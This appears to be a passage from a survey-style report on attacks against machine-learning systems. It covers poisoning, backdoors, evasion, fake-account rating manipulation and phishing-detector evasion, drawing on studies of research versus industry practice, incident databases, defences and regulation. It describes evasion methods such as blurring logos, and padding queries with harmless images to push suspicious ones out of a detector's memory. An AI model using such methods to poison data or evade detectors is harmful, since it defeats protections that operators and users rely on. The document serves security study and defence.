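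### How the form of the data shapes the attack

Attackers have the most freedom with images, because they can change each pixel slightly. With text, they have to add words or rewrite whole passages, but they can choose from a huge number of rare phrases to use as triggers.

A program must still run after an attacker changes it. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), changes to network traffic are also restricted because its features are closely related. For example, an attacker who sends more packets usually also changes the total amount of data and the length of the connection.

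An attacker can give a planted patient record any values within a plausible range, but can only pick a winner when rigging a vote. Vote rigging therefore has to rely on how many votes the attacker casts and in which battles.

Sound is continuous, like a picture, but speech recognition has proved harder to attack with the methods developed for images. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which researchers could estimate a recogniser's gradients but could not apply any existing gradient method directly, so they had to use their knowledge of audio instead. Speech recognisers can also be attacked by poisoning their training data. Goldblum and colleagues describe one such attack, VenoMave, which makes a recogniser mishear one person's recording of a particular digit.

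People who attack product ratings create fake customers. Goldblum and colleagues cite attacks that calculate the most damaging combination of ratings for these accounts to give, and others that make the ratings look genuine. An invented example shows why a few accounts may be enough. Suppose a shop recommends a lamp to everyone who buys a bestselling desk if at least half of the people who liked the lamp also liked the desk. Ten people liked the lamp, and two of them also liked the desk. Six fake accounts that like both products raise the share to 8 out of 16, so the shop starts recommending the lamp. The attacker needs six accounts whether the shop has a thousand customers or ten million, because the share includes only people who liked the lamp. If 10,000 people had liked the lamp and 2,000 of them had also liked the desk, the attacker would need 6,000 accounts.

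Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a system that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The system represents accesses as a graph, in which each access is a link between an employee and a patient. The attacker opens other records as cover, so that the target access looks normal. When the attacker could see a whole week's log, with about 82,500 accesses, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target accesses and 100% of the cover accesses. With only part of the log, these figures fell to 70% and 25%.

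Even the weaker attacker saw about 30% of the log. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see about 140 accesses in a week, less than 0.2% of the log. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detection model, and an employee with that access could probably bypass the system.

### Does open access explain the pattern?

One explanation is that a dataset is weak when strangers can add to it, its checks test form rather than truth, and copies persist. Web text fits this description well. A comment denying that gravity exists in Australia passed the Dolma 3 filters, and FineWeb's filters rejected nonsense text more because its full stops had been removed than because it was nonsense.

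Evasion and extraction don't require the attacker to add or change training data, so open access does not explain them. Hardly anyone can add a picture to ImageNet now, yet small changes to an input image can make almost any ordinary classifier trained on it misclassify that image.

It also doesn't fully explain poisoning. Post-training data often comes from a limited group of contractors, but a few poisoned examples can still have a large effect because the datasets are small and each instruction example shows the model exactly what to write. The effect also depends on how much clean data covers the same subject. Nightshade and the fake customers have to outweigh that data, while a backdoor with a rare trigger has little to outweigh.

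Open access alone does not seem to lead to attacks, since a search for malicious buyers of the expired domains in link lists found none. Spammers, however, keep attacking filters even though the operators watch for them and can retrain. The difference is probably due to money, because a spammer earns something as soon as a message gets through, while someone who poisons an image collection must wait for a developer to train on it and then find a way to profit from the resulting model.

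### What researchers can get hold of

Another explanation is that the evidence reflects which datasets are public and easy to study. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against those attacks. Of the 88, 63% used images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 80% used benchmark data, and 20% tested a real system. The count excludes machine learning conferences, but Cinà and colleagues also found that most work on poisoning concerned computer vision, even though researchers had studied poisoning earlier in cybersecurity.

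Most of the research is on images, but the known attacks on benchmark images are demonstrations by researchers. Spam and malware receive far less attention, although they have some of the best-documented incidents.

Results on convenient datasets may also not hold elsewhere. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of Fawkes, a tool that alters photographs of people to protect them from face recognition. It worked against classifiers trained on small datasets, but later research found it ineffective against real systems.

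In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared researchers' assumptions with answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked what share of the training data came from public sources, where an outsider might be able to alter it. The last column is approximate because the survey's answer ranges did not match those used for the papers, and 20.7% of participants did not answer.

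| Share of training data open to alteration | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | Under 30.3% |

Most papers therefore assumed a share that was uncommon in practice. The mismatch is probably larger than it appears, because a company that takes 20% of its data from public sources may use thousands of websites, and one attacker would control only a few of them. Only 6.6% of participants said the finished training set was open to outsiders.

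Poisoning can still be practical, because later experiments on language models succeeded with far less than 1%, and a closed dataset gives no protection against a poisoned ready-made model. In the survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models made by somebody else. The survey also provides little evidence about the companies that pretrain large language models. It ran in 2023, a third of the participants worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees, and Grosse and colleagues did not send it to people who worked only with systems such as ChatGPT.

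Evasion research has a similar problem. Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, the access an attacker needs to follow the gradient directly. Most of the query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but just 4.8% of participants allowed that number. More allowed none (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.6%) or an unlimited number (15.5%).

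Company data also usually had fewer features per example. More than half of the participants worked with 10 to 1,000, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who relies on many tiny changes therefore has fewer values to alter, though the attack on warfarin doses shows that a dataset whose records have only 67 fields can still be badly poisoned.

### What incident databases record

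In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a later talk, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that came from adversarial examples.

A keyword search would miss reports that describe an attack in other words, and victims may never notice a successful evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore also looked at data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages from their appearance. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers checked these pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the software, which took them through about half of the set.

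The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some pages had no logo. These methods take almost no effort, so an attacker has little reason to calculate gradients. But the sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-made adversarial example would have made the detector confidently accept the page, so the researchers would not have seen it. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out gradient-based attacks.

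In a 2021 phishing contest, four teams each altered ten pages so that all ten got past seven detectors. The winners used 320 queries and relied on expert knowledge of web pages, but the work took two people until the last day of the six-week contest. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982 queries, probably by an automated method that took little human effort. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which would rank the winners' attack as the easiest, although a criminal might well prefer the automated one.

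Other lists mix crimes with demonstrations. Eykholt and colleagues review four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. In three of them, security researchers either attacked a system to test it or found leaked information that would help someone attack it. The fourth was a crime in which two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to get past a face-recognition check in 2018, and then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises the same objection to many attacks that people describe as "real-world". Academics carried some of them out without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.

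Cinà and colleagues list several incidents that they consider real poisoning. Besides Tay, they include Chinese and Korean chatbots that learned offensive statements, manipulation of search suggestions, and extremists who labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to influence Google's image search. All are crude, and people noticed them because the output was offensive. A backdoor that activates only on a secret trigger would be much less likely to be recorded in any database.

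Researchers' choice of topics therefore explains why so much of the literature is about images, but it does not explain the incidents involving spam, malware and web text. Those incidents mostly affected datasets to which strangers can add data. The lack of known incidents elsewhere is weaker evidence about how secure other datasets are, because attacks that are hard to notice are rarely reported.

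### Matching defences to weak points

No single defence covers all these weaknesses, because each acts at a different stage.

| Weak point | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A file changes after someone lists it | A hash for each file | Files that were bad from the start |
| Someone edits a page just before the snapshot | Random order or a delay | False statements that no editor corrects |
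| Text looks normal but is false | Checks against known facts | Claims the reference data does not cover |
| One person supplies too much data | Limits per account or source | Attackers with many accounts |
| Poison is already in the training set | Robust training, such as TRIM or differential privacy | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Someone discovers poison after training | Records of each example's source | Effects on models that nobody retrains |

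The defences can also conflict. In federated learning, cryptography can hide each user's contribution from the central server, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that the server then can't screen those contributions for poison. An attacker can also disguise manipulated data using the noise that differential privacy adds.

Eykholt and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test their detector for the queries that precede evasion. It compares each query with the last 50, because an attacker usually sends many similar pictures in a row. On a model hardened by adversarial training, it stopped 93 of 100 gradient-based attacks and 87 of 100 attacks that used only the model's outputs. On an ordinary model, it stopped 59 and 76, respectively. The gradient-based test is somewhat artificial, since an attacker with a copy of the model could prepare the picture without sending the operator any queries.

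Attackers could also evade the detector by sending harmless pictures between the suspicious ones. Once they sent enough to push the earlier queries out of the detector's memory, they succeeded almost every time. The extra pictures make an attack slower and more expensive, but the test followed only one user, and an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

Facebook combines several checks to block spam. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the system looks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then at the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check failed, and so gets little feedback for improving the attack. Dataset builders could also use the first three checks on contributors, but when they crawl web pages, they usually know much less about the authors than Facebook knows about its accounts.

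### Official guidance and law

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, guidance that advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where their data came from, check it with cryptographic hashes, and use digital signatures to show who made each change. These measures work well against altered files and missing records. They give less protection against a contributor who submits false data from the start, because a signature confirms who supplied a file but not whether its contents are true.

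Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns high-risk systems, calls for measures against both poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification crucial, because outsiders can reach the data or the model in some systems but not in others. The phrase also allows a company to decide that a threat does not apply to it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants' knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to how open their systems were. The researchers conclude that regulation is needed because security is not a main consideration when companies decide who gets access.
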